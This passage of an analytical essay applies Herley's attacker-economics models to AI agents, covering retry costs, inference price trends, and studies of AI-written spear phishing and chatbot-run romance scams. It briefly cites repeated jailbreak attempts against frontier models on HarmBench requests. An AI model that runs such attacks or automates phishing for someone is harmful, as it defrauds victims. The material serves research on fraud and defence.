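Herley expects such attackers to choose a cut-off based on how many failed attempts they can survive. If k is the longest run of attempts they will accept between successes, the slope becomes ((1−d)/d)·(1/k). At a density of one in 10,000, an attacker who needs a victim every 20 attempts must use a slope of 500, although a slope of 10 would be the most profitable. With a 90% classifier, this cuts the share of viable targets pursued from about 36% to 0.6%. A poor attacker therefore leaves alone many people whom a rich one would find profitable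 to attack, at least until the first few successes pay for more attempts.

### Why the scammer says Nigeria

The Nigerian scam, also called the 419 scam after a section of the Nigerian criminal code, offers the reader a share of a fortune and then asks for fees in advance. The scam is so well known that mentioning Nigeria looks like a mistake. Yet on a website that collects such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. Herley doesn't think stupidity explains this, because the scam takes skill in manipulation and invention. Scammers who can make up elaborate stories could presumably also name a different country.

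He explains that sending the emails costs almost nothing, but the work begins when people reply, because someone has to answer them, often many times and sometimes by phone. In the model's terms, the scammer attacks only the people who reply, and the false positives are those who correspond for weeks and then back out. The wording of the first email serves as the classifier because it determines who replies. A ridiculous story drives away people who have heard of the scam, look it up or ask a sensible relative. Those who reply anyway are much more likely to pay.

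As an invented example, suppose that each correspondence costs the attacker $20 and each victim pays $200. An absurd email brings 100 replies, and 20 of these people pay, so the attacker earns $4,000 at a cost of $2,000. A believable email sent to the same addresses brings 2,000 replies, and 40 of these people pay. The attacker has twice as many victims but spends $40,000 to earn $8,000, a loss of $32,000.

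Economists call it a separating equilibrium when people who differ in some way that outsiders can't see sort themselves by what they choose to do. Marginal Revolution's *Spam and the separating equilibrium* (2012) applies the term to spam.

Herley's explanation is neat, but the evidence for it is thin. Its main weakness, as Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out, is that Herley counts the emails scammers send but has no data on which ones make money. Perhaps beginners with no better option send huge numbers of Nigerian stories that hardly ever work, while a few experienced scammers earn far more with other stories.

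Copying could also explain the pattern. If the early scammers were Nigerians who did well, friends and relatives would have used the same script, and one would expect imitators in the neighbouring countries that appear in Herley's data. There may be practical reasons too, since some victims travel to check that the deal is real. In one story, the scammers received an American "partner" in government offices, with an accomplice playing a minister. A Nigerian scammer would struggle to stage that in Romania. Cognition and Culture suggests testing Herley's idea by checking whether scammers from elsewhere pretend to be Nigerian, though there would be other explanations even if they did.

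Davi Ottenheimer, president of the security consultancy flyingpenguin, objects to the word "gullible". He and his mother, the anthropologist Harriet Ottenheimer, collected and analysed advance-fee fraud ("419") emails for seven years. They report that the victims were mainly well-educated Westerners, such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers, whose past success had made them confident they could handle the risk. Some had no fortune of their own and used other people's money. These findings count against Herley's description of the victims more than against his model, which requires only that the people who reply are likely to pay, as a confident banker who ignores warnings from friends would be.

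Ottenheimer's explanation of the Nigerian setting is a credible alternative, though. He thinks that Africa triggers a bias in some readers and lowers their defences, so the setting attracts victims, whereas Herley thinks it mainly repels everyone else. Sending similar people either the Nigerian story or a believable one set elsewhere could show which is right, but only scammers are in a position to do that with real money. If Ottenheimer is right, the believable story would find fewer victims; if Herley is right, it would find more victims but earn less.

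The nearest thing to field data comes from a related fraud. *Scambaiter* (Park, Jones and colleagues, 2014) studied scammers who answer Craigslist advertisements, pretend to buy the goods, and send a fake payment notice or a bad cheque so that the seller ships the goods. Over about three months in 2013, the researchers posted 1,376 advertisements for goods at slightly more than Amazon charged for them new. A sensible buyer would ignore these, so nearly everyone who answered was a scammer. The advertisements drew 13,215 first messages from scammers.

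Unlike the Nigerian email, most of these first messages simply asked whether the item was still for sale. Many were identical, which suggests that software sent them. The scammers did little to choose their targets at this stage. They answered advertisements that a careful reader would have skipped, and the researchers found no link between the price of the item, which ranged from $80 to $7,000, and the number of scammers who replied.

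This fits the model reasonably well, because the first message was cheap. Park and colleagues found bulk email accounts on sale for between half a cent and nine cents each, and scammers used each account for an average of three conversations, so the address cost at most three cents per conversation. The next stage seems to have taken more work. Four-fifths of the first messages directed replies to a different address, usually one that the scammers kept for longer, and their angry messages when no goods arrived suggest that people did some of it by hand. When the researchers answered 8,048 first messages, only 1,626 scammers wrote again. The scammers may have been dropping weak prospects, but blocked accounts or scammers who had spotted the decoy would produce the same figure.

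The Craigslist scammers had little reason to repel anyone. Someone who has advertised an item already wants to hear from a buyer, and the fraud takes only a few partly automated emails, so false positives waste little effort. Half of the recorded internet addresses and 70% of the shipping addresses were in Nigeria, yet 91% of the phone numbers the scammers gave were American. Scammers based in Nigeria can evidently pretend to be somewhere else. That makes it a little less likely that senders of 419 emails mention Nigeria only because they can't do better, though the two groups may be different people.

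*How Vulnerable Are We To Scams* (2015) describes an experiment in which typical users found recent scams, many of them targeted, substantially more credible than traditional ones. So traditional scams do put most people off, as Herley's explanation requires, but whether this increases profit is still an open question. Scams may have become more believable because scammers now select their targets before writing to them, and so have less need for an email that filters out unlikely victims.

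### Why most people never meet a targeted attacker

Herley's 2010 paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compares attackers who put effort into each target with bulk attackers. Its example is the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign, which sent about 350 million messages and made about $2,800 in sales. The paper assumes that the campaign cost as much as it earned. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour at the minimum wage on each target can reach 386 people. The bulk attacker reaches about 900,000 times as many.

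To earn as much, the targeted attacker has to make up that factor through a higher success rate, more valuable victims or both. If they make the same $100 sales as Storm, they need 28 buyers from 386 people, or about 7%, which isn't impossible. The paper accepts that a targeted attacker could earn as much when mass attacks succeed as rarely as Storm's, but argues that this won't last. Mass attackers compete for anything they can get in bulk, and stolen passwords and hijacked computers lose value as the supply grows, while an hour of the targeted attacker's time costs the same as before.

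Personalising messages doesn't by itself earn an attacker enough to pay for the effort spent on each target. The paper cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 4.5 times as many, 72%, fell for a personalised one. At Storm's earnings, an improvement of that size would be worth less than three thousandths of a cent per message, so a mass attacker could afford personalisation only if it were fully automatic.

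So the targeted attacker needs victims who are worth far more than average. If the mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, a targeted attacker whose victims are worth 1,000 times the average still needs ten times the success rate to match the mass attacker's earnings. Such victims exist where value is concentrated among a few people, as wealth is. According to the abstract of *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. The value must also be visible from outside, because an attacker who can't tell which targets are worth more can do no better than choose at random.

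*Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, which Herley wrote with Dinei Florêncio, tries to explain why most people neglect basic precautions and come to no harm. When one attacker works on one victim, the defence is only as strong as its weakest link, because a determined attacker tries everything and gets in through whatever the victim forgot to protect. Security experts often assume this model, but someone who attacks a whole population faces what the paper calls a sum-of-effort defence, in which the attacker's return depends on how well people are protected on average. A person with a terrible password is safe if too few others have one to make attacking that weakness worthwhile.

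People are also protected because they far outnumber attackers. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* points out that even if there were two million cybercriminals, about a third of the number of software developers, two billion users would outnumber them 1,000 to one, so there could not be a persistent attacker for every user.

People are safe in this way because an attempt costs more than the attacker would gain from the average person, not because of their own defences. That safety weakens as soon as something, such as an AI agent, makes attempts cheaper.

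## What does repeating an AI agent's attempt cost, and when should it stop?

In Herley's model, an attacker tries each target only once. An AI agent can try the same target again for the price of another run, and because its runs differ, a second try may succeed where the first failed. Whether another try is worth paying for depends on what we can infer about the target from the earlier failures.

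Suppose first that they say nothing, so that every try succeeds with the same probability p whatever happened before. Then all of k tries fail with probability (1−p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−p)^k.

If each try has a success probability p of 1%, an agent needs 69 tries for an even chance of at least one success and 299 for a 95% chance. On average it needs 1/p = 100 tries, so if each try costs c = $2, the expected cost per success is c/p = $200.

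On this assumption, the hundredth try has the same chance of success as the first, so if the first was worth its cost, the hundredth is too. An attacker with enough money should therefore either continue until something works or never start.

### Why a second try is worth less than the first

Assuming an equal chance of success on every target can make retrying look more useful than it is. A 10% success rate can mean that the agent has a 10% chance on every target, or that it always succeeds on one target in ten and never on the rest. Retrying works very well in the first case but is useless in the second.

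In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repetition helps by having language models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times. One of their tests, SWE-bench Lite, consists of 300 real faults in public software, with test programs that check whether a repair works. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the faults with one try each, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250.

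The model needed about 250 tries per fault to repair 58% of the faults. Five would have been enough if every try had the same independent 15.9% chance of success on every fault.

It was still a good result for repetition. The best system of the time managed 43% with one try per fault. Each DeepSeek try cost 0.72 cents, and five of them repaired more faults than one try by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the money. But the returns fell quickly. The first try cost 4.5 cents per repaired fault. Going from five tries to 250 cost another $1.76 per fault and repaired another 26% of them, which is about $6.70 for each extra repair, or 150 times as much. (Stopping at the first success would lower that figure, but only to about $3 at best.)

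Pythia, a family of small models, solved none of the programming-contest problems in the study, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the slow improvement. On any single problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over many problems, that chance shrinks only as a power law, so each doubling of the tries removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining failures. This happens because a few problems have success rates very close to zero, and later tries go to these hard problems after the easy ones are solved.

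If success rates across problems are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, averaging 50%, the share still unsolved after k tries is 1/(k+1), or 10% after nine tries. If every problem had a 50% success rate, 0.2% would still be unsolved after nine tries.

The paper finds the same pattern in an attack where researchers had repeatedly tried to get frontier AI systems to answer 159 harmful requests from a test set called HarmBench. The success rates had a tail of very hard requests. One smaller model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, had no such tail, and its failures didn't follow the power law. Persistence probably works best when a defence is weak against every request.

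Improving an attempt is sometimes worth more than repeating it. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a coding task that an agent solved 47% of the time from the original description at low thinking effort, and 99% of the time at high effort. Ten versions of the description with more structure averaged 99.6%. By the retry formula, reaching 99% at low effort would take eight independent tries. But an attacker who can stop at the first success needs only 2.1 tries on average, so high effort is cheaper only if it costs less than about 2.1 times as much per run. If the low-effort failures share a cause, such as an unclear description, the tries aren't independent, and it is worth paying more than 2.1 times as much per run to change the method. The effect was unusual, though, because in four of the five tasks the agent succeeded almost every time at any setting.

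### When to give up

When some targets are solvable and others are not, each failure is evidence that the target is unsolvable. Suppose one target in ten is solvable, and each try on a solvable target has a 20% chance of success. If a success is worth $1,000 and a try costs $5, a try breaks even at a 0.5% chance of success.

The first try has a 10% × 20% = 2% chance of success, so it brings in $20 on average. The odds that the target is solvable start at 1 to 9. Each failure multiplies those odds by 0.8, because a try fails 80% of the time on a solvable target and every time on a hopeless one.

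| Failures so far | Chance that the target is solvable | Chance that the next try succeeds | Expected gain from the next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 2.00% | $20.00 |
| 1 | 8.2% | 1.63% | $16.33 |
| 2 | 6.6% | 1.33% | $13.28 |
| 3 | 5.4% | 1.08% | $10.77 |
| 4 | 4.4% | 0.87% | $8.71 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.70% | $7.03 |
| 6 | 2.8% | 0.57% | $5.66 |
| 7 | 2.3% | 0.46% | $4.55 |

The seventh try is worth slightly more than its $5 cost, but the eighth isn't, so the agent should stop after seven failures. If a try costs $25, the agent should never start, because the first try is worth only $20 and later tries have worse odds.

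An attacker who follows the seven-try rule succeeds on 7.9% of targets, spends about $33 on each and makes an average profit of about $46 per target. Trying each target only once would make $15 per target. Making more than seven tries reduces the profit, and an agent that made up to 22 tries at every target would lose money.

Someone who saw only the 2% average and assumed independent tries would calculate a 51% chance of success after 35 tries, when the true chance can't exceed 10%. They would also expect a profit from every try, however many had failed.

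The rule of seven applies when the attacker has enough money to make every profitable try. On a fixed budget, a first try at a new target is more likely to succeed (2%) than a second try at an old one (1.63%). With $5,000, an attacker can try 1,000 targets once and expect 20 successes, or try about 150 targets up to seven times each and expect 12. Spammers mostly take the first approach, which works as long as new targets are free. If each new target costs more than a little over a dollar to find, a second try at an old one yields more successes per dollar.

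The share of solvable targets plays the same role as density in Herley's model. With these figures, at least one target in 40 must be solvable for the first try to pay off. Attackers can learn this share only by paying for tries, so, like Herley's attacker, they can run out of money before they learn it.

### The cost of finding out whether it worked

So far the checking cost, v, has been zero. Let r be the share of tries that end in a claim of success, true or false, and suppose the attacker checks every claim. The average try then costs c + r·v, and each real success costs

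(c + r·v)/p.

Suppose an agent costs $1 per run, succeeds once in 1,000 runs, and falsely claims success on 5% of them. In 1,000 runs it claims success 51 times, and the attacker has to check those claims to find the real one. At $20 per check, the real success costs $2,020, with $1,000 spent on runs and $1,020 on checking.

If the price of a run fell tenfold, to ten cents, the cost of a success would fall much less than tenfold, to $1,120. Cutting false claims from 5% to 1% at the original price would help nearly as much, lowering the cost to $1,220.

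Having to check the agent's claims is also a reason to stop earlier, because each failure lowers the chance that the next try will succeed but not the chance of a false claim. In the stopping example, suppose the agent makes a false claim on 5% of its tries and an expert charges $100 to check a claim. The break-even success rate then rises from 0.5% to 1.1%, and the agent should stop after three failures instead of seven.

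Some results are easy to verify. A spammer can see when a sale is made, and a password either opens the account or doesn't. A test program can show whether a software repair works, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof line by line. In cases like these v is close to zero, and an attacker can discard thousands of failures without reading them. By contrast, a specialist may need hours to confirm a report that a program contains an exploitable flaw, unless the agent can demonstrate the flaw in a way that a simple program can check.

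Brown and colleagues tested a small Llama model on mathematics problems with no automatic check. It produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of the problems in 100 tries and for 98.44% in 10,000. The researchers then had software pick the final answer, by majority vote or with a second model trained to score answers. The extra tries barely raised the share of problems that either method got right, and the biggest gain was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Newer models probably pick answers more accurately, but their mistakes still hurt an attacker who relies on them.

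Confirming that a result is real doesn't show what it is worth. An agent may truthfully report that it has copied a thousand documents, but somebody still has to find out whether any of them is worth money. Herley's point that access is easier to get than cash applies here too. Some checks carry risk as well as taking labour, since trying a stolen password can alert the owner.

### What a run costs, and which way the price is moving

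Agents in current use differ widely in price. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compares agents that answer questions by querying databases, at list prices of 6 October 2026. A basic run costs $8.46 per task with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM, a Chinese model, about 150 times less. The GLM figure is an upper limit because it leaves out any discount for text that the provider has already processed. Using several agents together multiplies the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the type of model.

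If a run against a $200 account cost the same as one of these database tasks, Astra would have to succeed once in 24 tries to break even and GLM once in about 3,600. With unlimited targets, the attacker should choose the model with the lower cost per success (c/p), so Astra would have to succeed 150 times as often as GLM to be the better choice. With few targets, the profit on each one matters more. If GLM succeeds 1% of the time and Astra 10%, the average profit per try is about $1.95 with GLM and $11.50 with Astra.

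Most of the text an agent handles is its own history, which it sends back to the model at every step. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* breaks down the tokens and cost of coding runs at low effort, using the prices of the model Kimi K3. Previously processed input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while the model's output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost.

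The cost of a single run is hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that token use varies widely between coding problems, and between runs on the same problem. Runs that used more tokens were no more successful. This is consistent with high effort improving success if the expensive runs are mostly those where the agent gets stuck. In that case, an attacker could probably cap the spending on each run without losing many successes.

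Carlini and colleagues are counting on these prices to fall. How fast prices are falling depends on whether you measure the price per token or the price per finished task, which is the price per token times the number of tokens used. The two can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To score about 27%, OpenAI's o4-mini needed some 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about five million in December. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but each of the newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

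Most estimates show a steep fall in the price of a fixed level of AI performance. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten per year. *The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 report by the research institute Epoch AI, put the fall at 13-fold per year since 2023. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* repeats an example from the report. On a test of doctorate-level science questions, OpenAI's o3 cost $0.30 per question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score for $0.0004 per question.

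Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, is much more cautious. Zhu finds that the list price of a token, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. That estimate has a wide margin of error, and the price did not fall in the last seven months of the period. Zhu also withdrew an earlier result on the price of a completed task. The token counts behind it came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so they can't show how tokens per task changed over time.

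Zhu's main index covers all the models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI focus on the cheapest way to reach a given score. An attacker who is free to switch models cares about the cheapest way. This difference explains only part of the gap between the estimates, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, and its price per token fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 per year. The estimates that include token use are more relevant to an attacker, but they come from exam questions and coding problems, and none covers agents working against defended targets.

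Costs also fall unevenly. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch AI found that the cost of a new level of performance falls by 66% per quarter at first (75-fold per year) and by 32% per quarter two years later (fivefold per year). Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest and strongest models rises threefold to 18-fold per year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because these models are larger and do more reasoning. So attackers pay less and less for work that needs only last year's abilities, but more if they need the best model available.

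Cheaper tries mostly make new kinds of target worth attacking, and do much less to increase wins among the old ones. In the stopping example, cutting the price of a try from $5 to 50 cents raises the number of worthwhile tries from seven to 17. The share of targets the attacker wins rises only from 7.9% to 9.8%, because 90% of targets are still beyond the agent. A cut from $25 to $2.50 makes far more difference, because targets that weren't worth a single try become worth ten.

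### Why long tasks cost more than their length suggests

METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong and take more computing, so the chance of success p falls and the cost per attempt c rises.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used one of METR's charts to work out what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. At the task length where each model was cheapest, rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Longer tasks were much more expensive. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of 45 minutes and $120 an hour on tasks of two hours, while o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and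 a half, its full time horizon. An attempt at such a task costs $525, and since half of them fail, each success costs over $1,000.

Ord doubts the OpenAI figures, which METR seems to have estimated from the prices of an older model. The true costs could be several times lower. The models are also out of date. METR reported in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, about as long as its tests can measure reliably. Ord describes his evidence for rising hourly costs as moderate, which seems right. Still, it suggests that a new record horizon is a poor guide to what an attacker on a budget can do that year.

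The cost per success depends heavily on how p falls beyond the horizon. In the simplest model, the agent has the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, so its chance of success halves with each additional horizon's length. If an agent has a five-hour horizon and costs $2 for each hour the task would take a human, a five-hour task costs $10 per run and $20 per success. A 40-hour task costs $80 per run and succeeds 0.4% of the time, so each success costs about $20,000. In a milder model, the risk falls as the run goes on, and the chance of finishing the 40-hour task could be nearer 5%, for about $1,600 per success. METR's data fit both models about equally well. If the attacker stood to gain $10,000, the 40-hour task would be profitable under the milder model and lose money under the simplest one.

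In both models, the agent must finish the task in a single run. If the attacker can split the 40-hour task into eight five-hour stages, check each one for free and repeat only those that fail, each stage costs $20 on average and the whole task costs $160. A low checking cost is therefore worth most on long tasks, where it can reduce the total from $20,000 to $160. Programmers can often work this way because they can save their progress and go back to it. Someone breaking into a company's network may not be able to, because a failed stage can alert the defenders and close off the way in.

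## What changes when AI writes the phishing and runs the conversation?

Before language models, personalised phishing worked better than mass phishing but took too much labour to scale. AI takes over most of that labour. Whether this makes phishing more profitable depends largely on what happens after the victim clicks, which most experiments don't measure.

### A trial with 101 people

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (February 2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people and counted how many clicked the link. The participants came from universities and the surrounding areas, received $5 (or had it donated to charity), and expected "targeted marketing emails". The researchers split them at random into four groups.

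The control group received ordinary spam about a research workshop. The second group received an email inviting them to a research project at a top university. The researchers wrote it following expert advice on persuasion. For the third group, a GPT-4o agent searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a message based on the results. The fourth group's emails came from the same software, but the researchers could correct them before sending.

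In the control group, 12% clicked (3 of 26 people). The expert email got 54% (13 of 24), the fully automated emails 54% (14 of 26) and the corrected ones 56% (14 of 25). (The paper gives the sizes of the two AI groups the other way round in one place, but the percentages fit only this way.)

The AI emails clearly did better than ordinary spam. The finding that they matched emails by human experts is weaker, because only 26 people received the automated emails, and the true click rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. A formatting mistake also turned much of the text into a link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13, though the difference could be due to chance.

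Strangers would probably click less often than the participants, who had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which helped the software find the right person. The click rates also describe only messages that arrive, because the researchers dropped emails that spam filters had blocked during testing. The filters blocked none of the AI-written emails, but three-quarters of Storm's pharmacy spam never arrived. However, the preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports that only 60 of the 101 participants either clicked or claimed their payment within a week. Some of the others may not have been reading their email, in which case the click rate among people who did read it was higher.

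### From clicks to money

Everyone who clicked landed on a harmless survey, so the trial could not measure what a click is worth. To estimate profit, Heiding and colleagues multiplied the click rate by the chance that a click leads to money (the conversion rate) and by $136 per victim, an industry estimate. They found no credible conversion rates for phishing, so they used rates from legitimate online marketing, which ranged from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink, with a median of 2.35%.

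At the median rate, about 1.3% of the automated emails would bring in money. The success rate p in the break-even rule is this 1.3%, not the 54% who clicked.

For costs, they counted one cent per email for the web domains it comes from, four cents for AI where they used it, and human time. They valued the time at either the average American wage ($34.55 an hour) or a global average ($2.25). They reported profit per hour, but their inputs also give the figures per email:

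| At a 2.35% conversion rate | Ordinary spam | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time per email | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Success rate (p) | 0.27% | 1.27% | 1.27% |
| Average gain per email | $0.37 | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Cost at the American wage | $8.65 | $17.29 | $0.63 |
| Cost at the global wage | $0.57 | $1.14 | $0.09 |

AI phishing is profitable at both the American and the global wage, while phishing by a human expert is profitable only at the lower, global wage. At the lowest conversion rate, however, the average AI email brings in 44 cents, which covers its cost only at the global wage.

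The table probably exaggerates the advantage of AI, because the human costs don't match what the researchers did. They wrote one expert email and sent it to the whole group. Half an hour of work spread over 24 people is little more than a minute each, about the same as the AI. A spammer wouldn't spend 15 minutes on each copy of the same message either. Writing individually researched messages by hand took 34 minutes per target, but the researchers did this for only four people, to time the work. They expect a shared email to do worse with a larger, more varied audience, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

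A single conversion rate also probably doesn't fit every type of email. If Herley is right about Nigerian scams, people who respond to a crude message are more likely to go through with it than people who respond to a convincing one. Storm's rates ranged from 0.27% of visitors for pills to 8.3% for the postcard program. That is a 30-fold range, and all the marketing figures fall within it.

Heiding and colleagues say their profit estimates are probably too high because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money. One step between the click and the money is the fake login page. *PHISHGEN* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 38.7% of the phishing pages that language models built worked from start to finish, compared with 57.8% of a set of ready-made kits that criminals had used. But an attacker can test a page once and then use it for every target, so a broken page adds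 to the set-up cost and hardly affects the cost per attempt.

Careful review of the AI's work wasn't worth much. The software gathered accurate and sufficient information on 88% of targets. For another 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% of cases it profiled the wrong person. Fixing these problems and polishing the text took the researchers an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds per message, or $1.55 at the American wage. Even if the other 12% of emails were worthless and a reviewer fixed every one, the average gain would rise by only about 23 cents. An attacker can ignore this kind of unreliability because a badly aimed email costs five cents and is unlikely to have any consequences.

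### How large a campaign has to be

Heiding and colleagues estimate that the software took 260 hours to build, which comes to $16,120 at $62 an hour. With labour at the global wage, a campaign recovers this cost after 2,832 targets at the highest conversion rate, 9,878 at the median and 45,860 at the lowest.

The preprint had slightly higher numbers (2,859, 10,213 and 54,123) because it used the average Russian wage, $5.47 an hour, for cheap labour. The 2,859 figure still appears in the published paper's discussion. The lower wage matters more for the human expert, who at the median conversion rate goes from losing $2.00 an hour to earning $1.20.

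It also undermines both versions' claim that AI is more profitable than a human expert for groups of around 5,000 people, whatever the conversion rate. On the preprint's inputs, the saved labour covers the cost of the software after about 6,200 targets, which is close to the claimed 5,000. At $2.25 an hour, replacing human labour saves only about a dollar per target, so covering the cost takes about 15,500 targets.

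The paper's headline claim is that AI makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. Multiples that large come from comparing profit per hour, because the AI handles 30 targets in the time the expert takes for one. Per target, at the global wage and the median conversion rate, the AI makes $1.63 and the expert makes $0.60. An attacker gets the larger hourly advantage only while there are plenty of new targets.

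### What the price of a message leaves out

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, from May 2026, gives a much lower cost of $0.002 to $0.004 per email, but this covers only the tokens a model uses to write the message. It leaves out the cost of delivering the message, answering replies and getting the money. Heiding's figure of four cents also includes the cost of having an agent research the target.

Even the price of the writing looks slightly too low. In the same paper, an average GPT-4 run used 553 input tokens and 208 output tokens, which comes to 1.2 cents at the prices it quotes ($10 and $30 per million). The difference hardly matters when a success is worth $136.

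The paper also reports "success rates" of 60% to 94.3% for different models but doesn't define them. They come from 105 attempts per model at generating an email, so they presumably measure how often the model produced a usable one. They are easy to mistake for p, but the researchers didn't send any of the emails to the people described in them.

Seventy people rated emails on a five-point scale of suspicion. The AI-written phishing averaged 2.75 and real phishing 4.44, while genuine business emails from Enron scored around 3. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the real phishing came from a database of reported attacks, so somebody had already recognised those emails as phishing. The raters also weren't the targets, so they couldn't tell whether the personal details were right. The AI emails typically used one or two real facts about the target, and most of the other names and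 places were made up.

The paper concludes that attackers' main difficulty is once again delivering messages, rather than writing them. That seems right, but the conclusion covers only the stages before the victim replies.

### When AI holds the conversation

Many scams need weeks of conversation, which makes labour a much larger share of their cost. In romance-baiting, scammers befriend or court strangers by text message and then persuade them to put money into fake cryptocurrency investments. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, including 115 low-level scammers, most of whom had been trafficked.

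In one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% found targets and built trust. The other 13% included money launderers, technical staff and the managers who took over once the victim trusted the scammer. Recruits had to ask about a target's age, job, family, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. Gressel and colleagues attribute this filtering to the labour the next stage requires. Herley's model predicts this kind of selection, and here the recruits' questions serve as the classifier.

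The researchers then tested whether AI could do the trust-building. For a week, 22 people chatted by text with two partners they believed to be human, though one was a language model. Participants trusted the model significantly more, and 46% (ten people) complied with its request, against 18% (four people) for the human operators. With so few people, the exact gap isn't reliable. The trial covered only the trust-building stages, before anyone loses money, so it doesn't show how many people would have gone on to invest. The result is evidence against the idea that a long conversation would expose the software.

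If AI did all the work of the 87%, the division would still need the other 13%. If the number of those remaining staff has to grow with the number of victims, AI can cut the staff needed per victim by a factor of at most about eight. The saving on people who never pay could be much larger, because the scammers usually drop them before the managers get involved. AI is therefore especially good at cutting the cost of false positives, which forces attackers to be selective.

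### What cheaper attempts do to the choice of targets

Herley's selection model gives an idea of how much this could matter. Take a classifier that is 90% accurate, one viable person in 10,000, and a net gain of 20 times the cost of an attack, for example $400 and $20. Now suppose automation cuts the cost a hundredfold, to 20 cents, while the gain stays at $400. Heiding's inputs make that a reasonable round number. The cost per email falls about 13-fold at the global wage and 28-fold at the American one, and by about 350-fold if nobody spends even a minute on each email. Herley doesn't work out this case, but his formulas give these results per million people:

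| | $20 per attack | $0.20 per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people pursued (out of 100) | 0.6 | 51 |
| Non-viable people pursued | 7 | 36,400 |
| Attempts per victim | 14 | 720 |
| Spending per victim | $270 | $144 |
| Profit | $87 | $13,000 |

With automation, the attacker pursues 51% of viable people, up from 0.6%, and about 5,000 times as many non-viable people. The attacker succeeds once in 720 attempts instead of once in 14, yet makes 150 times as much profit. A falling success rate can therefore be a sign that an attack has become more profitable. Total spending rises 46-fold, although each attempt costs a hundredth as much.

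The attacker still has to be selective. Approaching all million people at 20 cents each would cost $200,000 and bring in about $40,000. Attacking everyone would break even only if the cost fell to about four cents per person.

AI might also improve how attackers select victims. A conversation that costs a few cents can collect the information that the compounds collect by hand, and a syndicate with thousands of past victims has the examples that Herley thought attackers would lack. In his model, raising the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 95% while each attack still costs $20 increases the share of viable people pursued from 0.6% to 6.5%. The hundredfold price cut has a larger effect, but better accuracy would add to it.

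### Would the absurd email still be worth sending?

In the earlier invented example, the absurd email drew 100 replies and 20 victims, while the believable one drew 2,000 replies and 40 victims. Each victim brought in $200, so when each correspondence cost $20, only the absurd email was profitable.

If AI handles each correspondence for 20 cents, the absurd email makes $3,980 and the believable one makes $7,600. The two are equally profitable at about $2.10 per correspondence. Below that price, the scammer loses more money from victims by driving away doubtful readers than it saves on correspondence.

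But this assumes that AI does everything. Suppose a person takes over to collect the money, as the managers do in the compounds, at a cost of $20 per case. If 10% of the people who won't pay get that far before backing out, the believable email makes $2,880 and the absurd one makes $3,420. The absurd email makes more whenever more than about 9% of non-payers reach the human stage. People who back out late may also report the scam, and cheaper computing doesn't reduce that risk.

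AI will probably push scammers towards believable openings, particularly in scams where most doubters drop out early or where software can also handle the payment. Romance-baiting already begins with an ordinary message, such as a text that seems meant for someone else, and the scammers filter out doubters during the conversation.

### Easy entry and scarce payment

All these profits depend on one attacker getting cheaper tools while everything else stays the same. Herley and Florêncio argued in *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008) that phishing is instead a tragedy of the commons, like a pasture that too many herders share. The amount of money that phishers can steal is limited, anyone can join in, and each phisher takes victims whom another would have had. People keep joining until the average phisher earns no more than they could doing something else.

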